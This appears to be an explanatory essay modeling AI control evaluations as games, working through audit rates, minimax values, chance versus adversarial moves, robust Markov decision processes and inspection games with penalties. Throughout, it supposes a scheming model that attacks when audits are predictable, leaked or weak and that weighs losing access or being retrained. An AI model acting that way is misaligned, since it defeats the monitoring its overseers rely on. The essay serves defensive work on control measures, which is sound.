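# Modeling AI control evaluations as games of adversarial choice and randomness

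## The evaluation as a game: players, strategies and value

An AI control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI model. It estimates how much harm the model could do under those safeguards if it were scheming, meaning that it behaves well when this serves a hidden aim and badly when it expects to gain. Evaluators assume the model is scheming, so they don't have to determine whether it is. A real schemer would have little reason to show its best attack during a test, so people play its part. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, an explainer from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes this as a game between two teams. A red team designs models that try to cause harm by getting around the controls, and a blue team sets up monitoring and other protective measures to stop them.

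A control evaluation measures a loss, which is the harm the red team managed to do against the blue team's safeguards. Evaluators may add the useful work lost because of the safeguards. The result depends on both teams, and a weak red team makes weak safeguards look strong. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) therefore counts a control evaluation as strong evidence only if the red team is better at subverting the safeguards than the model is. *Games for AI Control* (Griffin, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) modeled the exercise as a multi-objective, partially observable stochastic game. This is a game played in rounds, in which the state changes, the players see only part of it, and there is more than one aim to trade off.

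This game is large, but most of the ideas needed to understand it appear in a much smaller one, where two players each make one decision.

### Players, strategies and guarantees

A mathematical game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. The players here are the defender, who sets the safeguards and decides when to audit, and the adversary, which is the model, assumed to be scheming. An audit is a resource-intensive check of one piece of the model's work that finds any violation in it.

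A pure strategy is a complete plan of play, with an action for every situation the player might meet. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, calls such plans "master plans" and points out that, when the number of actions is finite, they in theory reduce a long game to a single move per player, the choice of a plan. If a player has only one decision to make, a plan is just an action. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among actions with chosen probabilities. The other side may know those probabilities but not the action drawn, as von Stengel notes in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022). A defender can therefore publish its audit rate and still keep secret which pieces of work it will audit.

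In a zero-sum game, one side's loss equals the other's gain, so a single number describes each outcome. Here that number is the defender's loss, which the defender wants to minimize and the adversary wants to maximize. The loss when the defender takes action *i* and the adversary takes action *j* is *L*(*i*, *j*). If the defender chooses actions with probabilities *p* and the adversary with probabilities *q*, the expected loss is the sum of *p*ᵢ *q*ⱼ *L*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of actions.

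A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed strategy of the other side. The guarantee of a defender strategy is the expected loss when the adversary plays a best response, which is the largest expected loss that any adversary strategy can cause. A mixed adversary strategy only averages the expected losses from its single actions, and an average never exceeds its largest term. The defender can therefore find the guarantee by computing the expected loss for each single adversary action and taking the largest.

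The adversary can reason in the same way from the other end. For each of its own strategies there is a smallest expected loss to which the defender could hold it, and the adversary looks for the strategy that makes this floor as high as possible. The floor can never lie above the defender's best guarantee, since the adversary cannot force a loss that the defender can prevent. In pure strategies there is usually a gap between the two. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies close it. His minimax theorem states that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions

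min over *p* of max over *q* of the expected loss = max over *q* of min over *p* of the expected loss.

The common number is the value of the game. The defender can guarantee an expected loss no higher than this value, and the adversary can guarantee one no lower.

Suppose each player in a zero-sum game makes the seemingly pessimistic assumption that the other will learn their probabilities and respond optimally. The strategies they choose are then best responses to each other, which Daskalakis (2017), in *The Minimax Theorem*, finds odd because neither player considers what the other is doing. Such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by deviating alone. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same payoff, and any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The defender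 therefore doesn't need to guess which equilibrium the adversary has in mind.

### The audit game

Suppose the model submits one piece of work. It has either followed its instructions or hidden an attack in the work. The defender cannot tell which by looking, and either audits the work or lets it through. The entries are the defender's losses.

| | Adversary complies | Adversary attacks |
|---|---|---|
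| **Defender audits** | 1 | −3 |
| **Defender skips** | 0 | 10 |

The defender loses 1 by auditing compliant work and 10 when an attack gets through. Catching an attack gains the defender 3, which can be read as the value of exposing a scheming model minus the resources spent on the check. These numbers are invented. As von Stengel shows, adding the same constant to every entry changes the game's value by that constant but doesn't change the best strategies. Changing the unit doesn't change them either.

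No pair of fixed actions is stable. If the defender always skips the audit, the adversary attacks. If the adversary attacks, the defender should audit. The adversary then does better by complying, which makes auditing a waste, so the defender should skip again. In pure strategies, the defender's best guarantee is 1, from always auditing, and the adversary's best floor is 0, from always complying. The value of the game lies between these two numbers.

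*Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) solves games of this kind by equalizing payoffs. If both players' optimal strategies mix over all their actions, each player's actions must have the same expected payoff against the other's strategy, because otherwise the player would shift probability toward the better action. A two-by-two game always has a pair of optimal strategies that are either both pure or both fully mixed. The audit game has no stable pair of pure strategies, so its optimal strategies are fully mixed and the method applies.

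If the defender audits with probability *p*, its expected loss is *p* when the adversary complies and −3*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 13*p* when the adversary attacks. Setting the two equal gives 14*p* = 10, so *p* = 5/7. This rate makes the adversary indifferent between attacking and complying, because attacking lowers its payoff by 4 (from 1 to −3) if the defender audits and raises it by 10 if the defender skips, and the expected loss and gain cancel at *p* = 5/7.

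Now let the adversary attack with probability *q*. The defender's expected loss is (1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 1 − 4*q* from auditing and 10*q* from skipping the audit. The defender is indifferent when these are equal, at *q* = 1/14. The threshold is this low because skipping instead of auditing reduces the defender's loss by only 1 when the work is clean but increases it by 13 when it is not.

Both guarantees are easy to check by hand.

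- The defender audits with probability 5/7. If the adversary complies, the loss is 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 0 = 5/7. If the adversary attacks, it is 5/7 × (−3) + 2/7 × 10 = −15/7 + 20/7 = 5/7. No mixture of the two can do better for the adversary, so the guarantee is 5/7.
- The adversary attacks with probability 1/14. If the defender audits, the loss is 13/14 × 1 + 1/14 × (−3) = 10/14 = 5/7. If the defender skips, it is 1/14 × 10 = 5/7. The defender cannot get below 5/7 whatever it does.

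The defender can keep the loss to at most 5/7, and the adversary can force at least that much, so the value of the game is 5/7, or about 0.71. Randomizing reduces the defender's loss by 2/7 compared with auditing everything.

The value is an average and does not limit the loss in any single outcome. Against a model that always attacks, the defender gains 3 five times in seven and loses 10 the other two. The defender's guarantee holds against every attack rate, so it does not depend on a forecast that the model will attack one time in fourteen. The 1/14 matters only for proving that no other defender strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. This robustness means the defender does worse than it could against some models. If the model never attacks, the optimal strategy still loses 5/7 on average, while skipping every audit would lose nothing.

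Auditing too rarely also hurts the defender much more than auditing too often. A defender who audits 80 percent of the time has a guarantee of 0.8, barely worse than the optimum, while one who audits 60 percent of the time has a guarantee of 2.2. Below an audit rate of 5/7, the adversary's best response is to attack, so each percentage point below that rate worsens the guarantee thirteen times as much as a percentage point above it.

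Here too, a test result can differ from the guarantee. If a defender audits half the time, the loss is 0.5 against compliance and 3.5 against an attack, so the defender is guaranteed to lose no more than 3.5. If the red team attacks in only a tenth of the runs, the evaluation will report a loss of about 0.8. That figure is accurate for that red team but badly underestimates the worst case. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, says of assessments in general that the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm possible.

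### The defender's problem as a linear program

Equalizing payoffs works for two actions a side. For larger tables there is a general method, linear programming, which minimizes or maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let *a* be the probability that the defender audits, *s* the probability that it skips, and *v* an upper bound on the expected loss. The defender's problem is to minimize *v* subject to

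- *a* ≤ *v* (the loss if the adversary complies),
- −3*a* + 10*s* ≤ *v* (the loss if the adversary attacks),
- *a* + *s* = 1, with *a* and *s* both at least 0.

The solution is *a* = 5/7, *s* = 2/7 and *v* = 5/7. Each additional adversary action would add a constraint, and each additional defender action would add a variable.

Every linear program has a dual, and the dual of the defender's problem is the adversary's problem. The adversary complies with probability *c* and attacks with probability *t*, choosing them to maximize *u* subject to *c* − 3*t* ≥ *u*, 10*t* ≥ *u*, *c* + *t* = 1 and *c*, *t* ≥ 0. The two problems have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming, and the minimax theorem follows.

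The audit game is an example. The adversary's optimal probabilities are 13/14 and 1/14. Multiplying the defender's first and second constraints by these, respectively, and adding the results gives 10/14 × (*a* + *s*) ≤ *v*. Since *a* + *s* = 1, the left side is always 5/7, so no defender strategy has a guarantee below 5/7.

Von Neumann's own proof used a different method. The link to linear programming emerged in October 1947, when George Dantzig explained his new ideas on the subject to von Neumann, who, as von Stengel recounts, responded with a lecture on duality. About three decades later, Leonid Khachiyan showed that linear programs are computationally tractable, and Daskalakis concludes that zero-sum games are too. This assumes the game has already been written out as a table, which may not be possible.

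### What the table takes for granted

A modeler has to make a series of decisions to get from a control evaluation to four numbers, and any of them could have gone differently. The chapter "The Rules of the Game" in Shapley and Shubik's *Game Theory in Economics* (1972) surveys such formal models. Its topics include information sets (which group the positions that a player cannot tell apart), recurrent positions and stochastic games.

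A chance move is an event drawn from a fixed probability distribution that no player controls. The audit game has no chance moves apart from the players' own random draws. If audits sometimes missed attacks, the modeler would have to choose between treating the misses as chance, with a fixed rate, and letting the adversary influence them. Letting the adversary influence them gives a game that is at least as bad for the defender, provided that the adversary could still choose the fixed rate.

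The value of the game also depends on what each player knows when it chooses. The audit game assumes that neither side sees the other's action before choosing its own. If the adversary could see whether an audit was coming, it would attack exactly when the defender skipped the audit, the defender could do no better than audit everything, and the value would rise from 5/7 to 1. If instead the defender could see the attack coming, the adversary would comply and the value would fall to 0. Acting on information can also hurt the player that has it. In an example from Karlin and Peres, a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables. When neither player knows the result, the maximizing player can secure 2.5. Suppose that player alone learns the result but must move first, in view of its opponent. If it simply picks the better row of whichever table applies, its choice reveals the result and it gets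 only 1.5, which is less than it would get by ignoring the result.

A player commits by fixing and disclosing its strategy, though not its random draws, before the other side chooses. Who commits first is a separate question from who sees which action. By the minimax theorem, a defender in a zero-sum game loses nothing by announcing an audit rate of 5/7, and an adversary would also lose nothing if it had to announce its attack rate first. In games that aren't zero-sum, the order of commitment can change the players' payoffs.

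Treating the game as zero-sum assumes that the model's goal is to maximize the defender's losses. In the table, a scheming model gains 1 whenever the defender audits clean work, but a model with a hidden aim of its own might gain nothing from that wasted effort. The zero-sum assumption is still cautious, because the guarantee of 5/7 holds against every adversary strategy, whatever the model's goals, as long as the four numbers describe the defender's losses correctly. The defender's own aims may also be hard to express as a single number, since there is a tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

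The audit game ends after one piece of work, while a deployed model produces many, and what happens to one piece can change what is possible with the next. Raghavan's master plans would turn this longer game back into a table, but the table grows very fast. Suppose the defender learns after each piece whether the model complied or attacked. For three pieces, a plan must fix one decision at the start, one for each of the two possible reports on the first piece, and one for each of the four possible pairs of reports on the first two. These seven decisions, with two options each, allow 128 plans. Ten pieces require 1,023 decisions, and the number of plans has 308 digits.

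## Which moves are choices and which are chance

When a model produces many pieces of work, the defender is uncertain about more than whether the model will attack. Users send different tasks, the defender audits randomly chosen pieces, and auditors sometimes miss errors. Before computing the game's value, the modeler must classify each uncertain event as a choice by the adversary, a random draw whose probabilities the defender sets, or a chance move whose probabilities neither side controls.

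### A test for assigning an event

An event is the adversary's choice if whoever produces it could condition on the defender's rule, and chance otherwise. You can't tell which it is from past frequencies alone. Suppose 1 in 100 pieces of a model's work has contained an attack. A model that fails at random could have produced this record, and so could a schemer that chose its attack rate based on the audits it faced. The two can be told apart only when the defender changes its rule, because random failures would continue at the same rate, while the schemer's attack rate could change.

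Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, distinguish terrorists, who may use the defender's plans to decide where to strike, from earthquakes, which cannot. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. It carries out the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. A different attacker might try whatever the experts rated most likely to succeed, and then the top prediction would come true even if a random number generator had produced the ranking.

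An attacker can make a forecast wrong without seeing the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox describe two attack plans, A and B, which succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing about it. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, saving 900,000 of those lives, or lightly against both, saving 800,000 whichever plan the attacker uses. B looks like the better plan, so a defender using a conventional forecast would protect only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defense saves 576,000. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar contrast in a model of many sites. Against chance, the best policy concentrates resources where they have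 the most impact, while against a strategic opponent it spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between choice and chance. Rios and Rios Insua recount a dispute in which Ezell and colleagues defended conventional risk assessment for terrorism. Brown and Cox report that Ezell and colleagues considered all probabilities, whether of attacks or natural hazards, to be conditional on what we currently know. This is reasonable for a single, fixed audit rule. But a defender choosing among rules needs to estimate the probability of an attack under each one, and if the estimate varies with the rule, the defender is solving a game again.

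Applied to a control evaluation, the test gives assignments like these:

| Event | Could its source respond to the defender's rule? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The model attacks or complies | Yes | Adversary's choice |
| A user sends a particular task | No, unless the model influences what users send | Chance |
| A tired auditor overlooks an attack | No | Chance |
| An auditor overlooks an attack designed to escape notice | Yes | Adversary's choice |
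| A random draw selects a piece for audit | The defender sets the rule itself | Defender's mixed strategy, if the draw stays hidden |

An event can be a choice even when a random mechanism produces it. A language model usually samples its output at random, but if it is scheming, it chooses the probability of an attack, and the sampling carries out a mixed strategy. In a middle case, the defender doesn't know whether the model is strategic. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* handles this case by deriving a strategic attacker's attack probabilities within the game model and taking a non-strategic attacker's as given, which requires a prior over the two types.

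### The audit game under wrong assignments

Suppose the defender in the audit game treats attacks as chance events with a fixed rate of 1 in 100. Skipping every audit then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while auditing everything has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−3) = 0.96. Any mixture falls between the two, so never auditing looks best. But a schemer that learns the defender never audits will attack every time, and the defender will lose 10 per piece, which is 100 times the forecast and 14 times the maximum expected loss of 5/7 that the defender could have guaranteed.

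A more cautious estimate of the attack rate doesn't fix the method. At a rate of 1 in 10, skipping has an expected loss of 1 and auditing has an expected loss of 0.6, so the defender audits everything, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 1. Every estimate below the indifference point of 1/14 leads to no audits, and every estimate above it leads to auditing everything, so no estimate singles out the audit rate of 5/7. If attacks happen purely by chance, randomizing between auditing and skipping can never do better than the better of the two, so the case for random audits depends on treating attacks as choices.

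The opposite mistake is to treat chance as a choice. Suppose a tired auditor misses 10 percent of the attacks they audit, whatever the attacks look like. The defender's loss from a missed attack is 11, with 10 for the attack and 1 for the wasted audit. Auditing an attack then has an expected loss of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 11 = −1.6. Equalizing the defender's losses from compliance and attack gives an audit rate of 10/12.6, or about 0.79, and the value of the game is also about 0.79. If the modeler instead lets the adversary decide whether each audit fails, every audit of an attack fails. The value of this overcautious model is 10, and its best strategy is never to audit, which is the same policy that the careless model produces.

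The defender's own draws can also go wrong. If the adversary can predict the audits, the value rises from 5/7 to 1, and a defender that doesn't notice may lose far more. At an audit rate of *p*, with attacks only on the unaudited pieces, the expected loss is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10 − 9*p*. The audit rate of 5/7, which was optimal when the draws were secret, now gives an expected loss of 25/7, or about 3.6. Randomizing cannot help against an adversary that sees the draw, because the adversary can respond to each action separately, so the loss from a mixture is an average of the worst-case losses of its actions.

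A leak of one draw in ten is enough to remove the whole benefit of randomizing. Suppose the adversary learns the draw with probability *e* and otherwise knows only the audit rate. At a rate of 5/7, the defender's guarantee is (1 − *e*) × 5/7 + *e* × 25/7 = 5/7 + 20*e*/7, which reaches 1 when *e* is 1/10. Up to that point 5/7 remains the best audit rate, and beyond it the defender should audit everything.

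### Games against nature

Game theorists often call the source of chance moves "nature", although it has no aims. The phrase "games against nature" dates back at least to Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an axiomatic study of criteria for making decisions in such games. Papadimitriou gave the phrase a computational meaning in *Games against nature* (1985), where he asked how hard it is to decide whether a player can do well when its choices alternate with random moves.

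*Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability* (Littman, 1999) describes the standard version, which uses a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The player sets the first variable, a fair coin sets the second, the player sees the result and sets the third, and so on. The problem is to decide whether the player can make the formula true with at least some threshold probability, such as 1/2. In the corresponding game between two opponents, a second player replaces the coin and tries to make the formula false, and the problem is to decide whether the first player can force it to be true.

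The player's chance of winning can differ greatly between the two games. For example, a formula might be true exactly when its first two variables are equal. A player who sets the first variable then wins half the time if a coin sets the second, but never wins if an opponent sees the first variable before setting the second.

Games against chance and games against an opponent can be solved in almost the same way. In both, one works backward from the final positions, taking the maximum value over the options at each of the player's moves, the average at each coin toss, and the minimum at each of the opponent's moves. The tree of possible plays is exponentially large, but a computer can explore one branch at a time and reuse its memory. The memory needed therefore grows only polynomially with the length of the game, so both problems are in the complexity class PSPACE.

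Both are also PSPACE-complete when the number of moves is polynomial in the size of the input. Every problem in PSPACE can therefore be translated efficiently into either of them, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for the entire class. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) states that playing against nature is as hard for the player as playing against an evenly matched opponent. The class stays the same even if the player's best chance of winning is always either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, so the difficulty doesn't come only from games where that chance falls between those values.

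Replacing an adversary with chance leaves the problem just as hard, partly because averages take a lot of work to compute. A search can often skip the remaining options at a choice once it finds one that is good enough, but both results of a coin toss contribute to the average. Littman saw this effect in experiments on randomly generated formulas with 20 variables. At peak difficulty, formulas in which coin tosses set every variable took more work than formulas that alternated choices and coin tosses, although complexity theory places the all-coin problem in a class that is no harder.

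Settling for a rough answer doesn't help in general. In the dynamic graph reliability problem, a traveler tries to cross a network whose links fail at random, with probabilities that depend on where the traveler is. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* that it is PSPACE-hard even to approximate, to within a factor of 2 to the power *n*ᶜ, the traveler's best probability of getting across, where *n* is the size of the input and *c* is some positive constant.

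A modeler who replaces a scheming model with a random one therefore can't expect the long game to become easier to solve in the worst case. These theorems cover only games in which the players see all earlier moves, which rules out secret audit draws. They also measure difficulty relative to the size of a compact description of the game, such as a formula, which may represent exponentially many positions.

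### Three kinds of move in one graph

A full model of an evaluation must include chance as well as both sides' choices. *Introducing nature* (LaValle, 2020) adds chance to a two-player game over states by letting the next state depend on the current state, each player's action and a random event. If the probabilities are known, the solution takes an expectation over the random event at every stage.

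A modeler can extend the audit game in this way by starting its graph with a chance vertex, where a task arrives. With probability 1/4 the task is sensitive, and an attack that escapes audit causes a loss of 28. With probability 3/4 the task is routine, and the loss is 4. The average loss is still 10. At the next vertex, the defender and the adversary choose their actions without seeing each other's choice. If audits are imperfect, another chance vertex follows, where the auditor finds or misses the attack. The modeler solves the game by working backward through the graph, taking averages at the chance vertices and solving a small table where the players choose.

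The result depends on who sees the task before choosing. (Audits catch every attack in these calculations.)

- If neither side sees it, the players face the average table, which is the original audit game, and the value is 5/7, or about 0.71.
- If both see it, there are two separate games. When an unaudited attack costs *L*, the optimal audit rate and the value are both *L*/(*L* + 4). This is 7/8 for sensitive tasks and 1/2 for routine ones, so the defender loses about 0.59 on average.
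- If only the adversary sees it, the defender must use one rate for both kinds of task. Its best rate is 7/8, with a guarantee of 7/8, because at any lower rate the adversary would gain by attacking the sensitive tasks.

The probabilities are the same in all three cases, so a chance vertex is fully specified only when the modeler also states which players observe its outcome.

### Chance with unknown probabilities

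An event can count as chance even if nobody knows its probability. *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* describes two ways to proceed. A decision maker who has gathered statistics can estimate probabilities from them, and one who has no idea what will happen can plan for the worst outcome. Robust models lie between these extremes, with the decision maker assuming that the true probabilities belong to a known set and planning for the worst member of it.

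Suppose the defender knows only that the auditor misses between 0 and 20 percent of attacks. The worst case is 20 percent, at which auditing an attack has an expected loss of −0.2. The best audit rate and the guaranteed loss both rise to 25/28, or about 0.89. This loss is about 0.1 higher than with a known miss rate of 10 percent, but far lower than the loss of 10 that results from letting the adversary decide every miss.

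The general version of this idea is the robust Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single player moves through a set of states, and each action in each state leads to the next state with known probabilities. A robust one replaces these probabilities with a set of candidates, called the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the result as a zero-sum game in which the decision maker picks a strategy and an adversary picks the probabilities. This adversary is used to find the worst case and need not be the scheming model.

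The uncertainty set is *s*-rectangular if the adversary can pick the probabilities in one state without restricting its options in another. The set 𝒫 is then a Cartesian product, 𝒫 = ×ₛ 𝒫ₛ, where 𝒫ₛ contains the permitted transition probabilities from state *s*. Under a stricter condition, *sa*-rectangularity, the adversary can also pick the probabilities for each action in a state separately. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the difference with three unknown probabilities, two of which belong to different actions in the same state. If each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the set is *sa*-rectangular. If one action's probability must be twice the other's, the set is only *s*-rectangular. If the probability in the second state must also equal one of those in the first, the set is neither.

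Rectangularity lets the modeler solve the problem one state at a time. For a given strategy, the worst-case expected loss *v*(*s*) from state *s* satisfies

*v*(*s*) = max over 𝒫ₛ of the expected value of [immediate loss + *γ* *v*(next state)],

where *γ*, a number below 1, discounts later losses. The worst choices for the separate states always fit together into one permitted choice for the whole process. Without rectangularity they may contradict each other. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the guarantee of a fixed strategy is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof turns the search for a route that visits every node of a network exactly once into a question about such a guarantee. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating the guarantee is NP-hard too.

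The common objection to rectangular sets is that they are too pessimistic, a reputation Ou and Bi (2024) note in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that shared parameters often link the probabilities in different states. A rectangular model ignores those links, so it allows combinations of probabilities that cannot occur.

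The audit game shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an auditor with limited attention checks one piece of code and one piece of text. The two miss rates always add up to 20 percent, but the defender doesn't know how they divide. If both pieces contain attacks and the defender audits both, its expected total loss is −6 + 14 × 0.2 = −3.2, however the auditor's attention is split. A rectangular set allows both miss rates to be 20 percent at once, which gives −0.4. The gap disappears if a scheming model can pick the split and decide separately whether to attack the code and the text. It then makes the auditor weak on one piece, attacks only there and complies on the other, so the defender's best guarantee is 25/28 per piece whether or not the set is rectangular.

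One reply to the objection is to use the weaker form of rectangularity. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that *s*-rectangular sets limit the conservatism, but every optimal strategy may have to be randomized. This is a small drawback for a defender that already chooses its audits at random.

Grand-Clément's results show that the value of memory can depend on whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed. In one of his examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the adversary decides at the start which is which. Without memory, the player's best strategy is to choose each action with equal probability, which reaches the good state half the time. With memory, the player can choose at random once, observe the result, and reach the good state in every later round. If the adversary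 can swap the actions in each round, memory doesn't help, and choosing with equal probability is optimal.

More generally, the rectangular model is exact when the adversary can change the probabilities every round after seeing the current state. If the adversary does this before seeing the decision maker's action, Grand-Clément proves that the best guarantee is the one that the best memoryless strategy achieves against the smallest *s*-rectangular set containing the original. If the adversary also sees the action first, as it does when audits are predictable, the same result holds with the smallest *sa*-rectangular set.

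Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the auditor's attention can shift after the kind of work is known, the miss rate can reach 20 percent for each kind, and −0.4 is the right figure for the two audits. If the split is a lasting trait of the auditor, −3.2 is right and the rectangular model is too pessimistic. Links between states can also matter when the probabilities change, if the adversary must set the probabilities for all states before it sees the current one.

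## Random audits as the defender's mixed strategy

The audit rate of 5/7 came from a zero-sum game, but a scheming model would have payoffs of its own. It might gain little from an attack that badly harms the defender, and it might lose a lot if an audit exposes it. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, follows rules it has reason to break. Here the defender is the inspector and the model is the inspectee.

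### Origins in arms control

In the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a limit on military production or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Dresher treated the problem as a game because the inspected side may tamper with the population being sampled to make detection less likely.

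Maschler (1966) dropped the zero-sum assumption in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. In his game, one player has promised to perform a duty, and the other can occasionally check whether it has. Their interests partly coincide. Von Stengel (2014) explains in *Recursive Inspection Games* that a caught violation is typically worse than compliance for the inspector too, because it means the inspection regime has failed.

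The audit game departs from this convention because the defender gains 3 by catching an attack. If the defender instead lost 2 when it caught an attack, it would have less reason to audit, and the attack rate that makes it indifferent between auditing and not auditing would rise from 1/14 to 1/9.

Later work applied inspection games beyond arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. The survey's 1995 version, also called *Inspection Games*, treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspectee, rather than nature, determines how the data depart from the hypothesis.

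*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behavior. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) adds that if violations happen anyway, the inspector wants to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. The simplest inspection game falls short of the ideal because some violations always continue in its equilibrium.

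### A model with its own payoffs

Suppose the model gets 0 for complying, a gain of *g* from an attack that the defender doesn't audit, and a penalty of *f* from one that it does. The defender's losses are the same as before. If the defender audits with probability *a*, an attack is worth (1 − *a*)*g* − *af* to the model. This is zero at

*a* = *g*/(*g* + *f*).

With *g* = 1 and *f* = 4, the rate is 1/5. The model does better by attacking if the defender audits less often than this, and by complying if the defender audits more often.

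As in the zero-sum game, each side must make the other indifferent in equilibrium. The defender's condition is still 1 − 4*q* = 10*q*, so the attack rate *q* is still 1/14. Each side's equilibrium rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. The zero-sum game is the special case in which attacking, compared with complying, gains the model 10 if the defender skips the audit and loses it 4 if the defender audits, so the audit rate is 10/(10 + 4) = 5/7.

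A larger penalty therefore lowers the audit rate and leaves the attack rate where it was:

| Penalty *f* (with *g* = 1) | Audit rate | Attack rate | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/14 | 5/7 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/14 | 5/7 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/14 | 5/7 |
| 19 | 1/20 | 1/14 | 5/7 |

To see why, suppose the penalty rises from 4 to 9 while the defender still audits a fifth of the work. An attack is now worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model stops attacking. The defender's audits then find only clean work, so it audits less. Once the audit rate drops below 1/10, attacking is worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, the defender audits a tenth of the work and the model attacks at the same rate as before. The defender spends less on audits but lets more of the attacks through, and these effects cancel, so its expected loss doesn't change.

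A change in the defender's own payoffs does reduce attacks. If each audit lowers the defender's payoff by half a unit less than before, the defender loses 0.5 by auditing clean work and gains 3.5 by catching an attack. The attack rate then falls to 1/28 and the defender's expected loss to 5/14, while the audit rate stays at 1/5.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect". When two sides try to outsmart each other, changing one side's incentives changes only the other side's behavior. Theories that look only at the offender predict that harsher punishment reduces crime, but many field studies have failed to confirm this. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, suggests the same effect as an explanation, since harsher punishment may instead reduce the efforts of police and prosecutors if they also respond to incentives.

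The argument holds only if the defender adjusts its audits to the attacks it expects. If the defender instead commits to a fixed audit rate, a higher penalty deters attacks.

The argument also relies more on the attack rate than the zero-sum analysis did. There, 1/14 was only a step in a proof, but here it is a prediction of what the model will do. The prediction is fragile because the model does equally well at any attack rate when the audit rate is exactly 1/5. Its payoffs give it no reason to choose 1/14, which is only the rate at which the defender has no reason to change its audits.

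### Fines and bonuses in the laboratory

So far the penalty has hurt the model without benefiting the defender. If the defender also collects the penalty, as an employer might collect a fine, catching an attack becomes more valuable to it, and the attack rate falls to 1/(14 + *f*). A fine of 4 lowers the rate from 1/14 to 1/18. If the defender instead pays a bonus whenever an audit finds clean work, auditing becomes more expensive, so the attack rate must be higher before an audit is worthwhile. A bonus of 4 raises the rate from 1/14 to 5/18.

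*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested predictions of this kind. In each round of the experiment, a worker chose high or low effort, and an employer decided whether to pay for an inspection that would reveal the choice. Equilibrium theory predicts that fines for shirking reduce shirking and that bonuses for compliance increase it. *Inducing Good Behavior* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2010) contrasted the equilibrium prediction with a simpler account based on "own-payoff" effects, in which people do more of whatever has become more rewarding for them, so bonuses should reduce shirking.

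Fines deterred shirking. *Inducing Good Behaviour*, a briefing on the experiment by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that bonuses did not make workers try harder, and that workers and employers together earned 19 percent more with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from fines, but workers earned less than they did without them.

These results support the use of fines, but they don't show whether penalties work when the inspector gains nothing from them. Equilibrium theory and the own-payoff account both predict that the fines in this experiment reduce shirking. Only a penalty that doesn't change the inspector's payoffs would distinguish the two theories, because equilibrium theory then predicts no change in shirking, while the own-payoff account predicts a drop.

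### What a model could lose

The workers in the experiment lost money, but a model has no wage, so *f* must stand for something else. For a scheming model, *f* would be the damage an exposed attack does to its hidden aim, for example because the model loses access to the systems it works on or is retrained to remove the aim. This penalty is large only if the model expects to keep something useful to that aim by complying. A model that expects its developer to replace it next week, whatever it does, has little to lose. As *f* approaches zero, *g*/(*g* + *f*) approaches 1, and the defender has to audit nearly everything to remove the incentive to attack.

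The defender can't observe *g* or *f*, and misjudging them can lead to large losses. Suppose it audits 1/5 of the work because it believes the penalty is 4, but the true penalty is 3. Deterring the model would take an audit rate of 1/4, so the model attacks every time, and the defender's expected loss is 10 − 13/5 = 7.4. The zero-sum rate of 5/7 doesn't depend on estimates of *g* or *f*, and it removes the incentive to attack for every model whose penalty is more than 0.4 times its gain.

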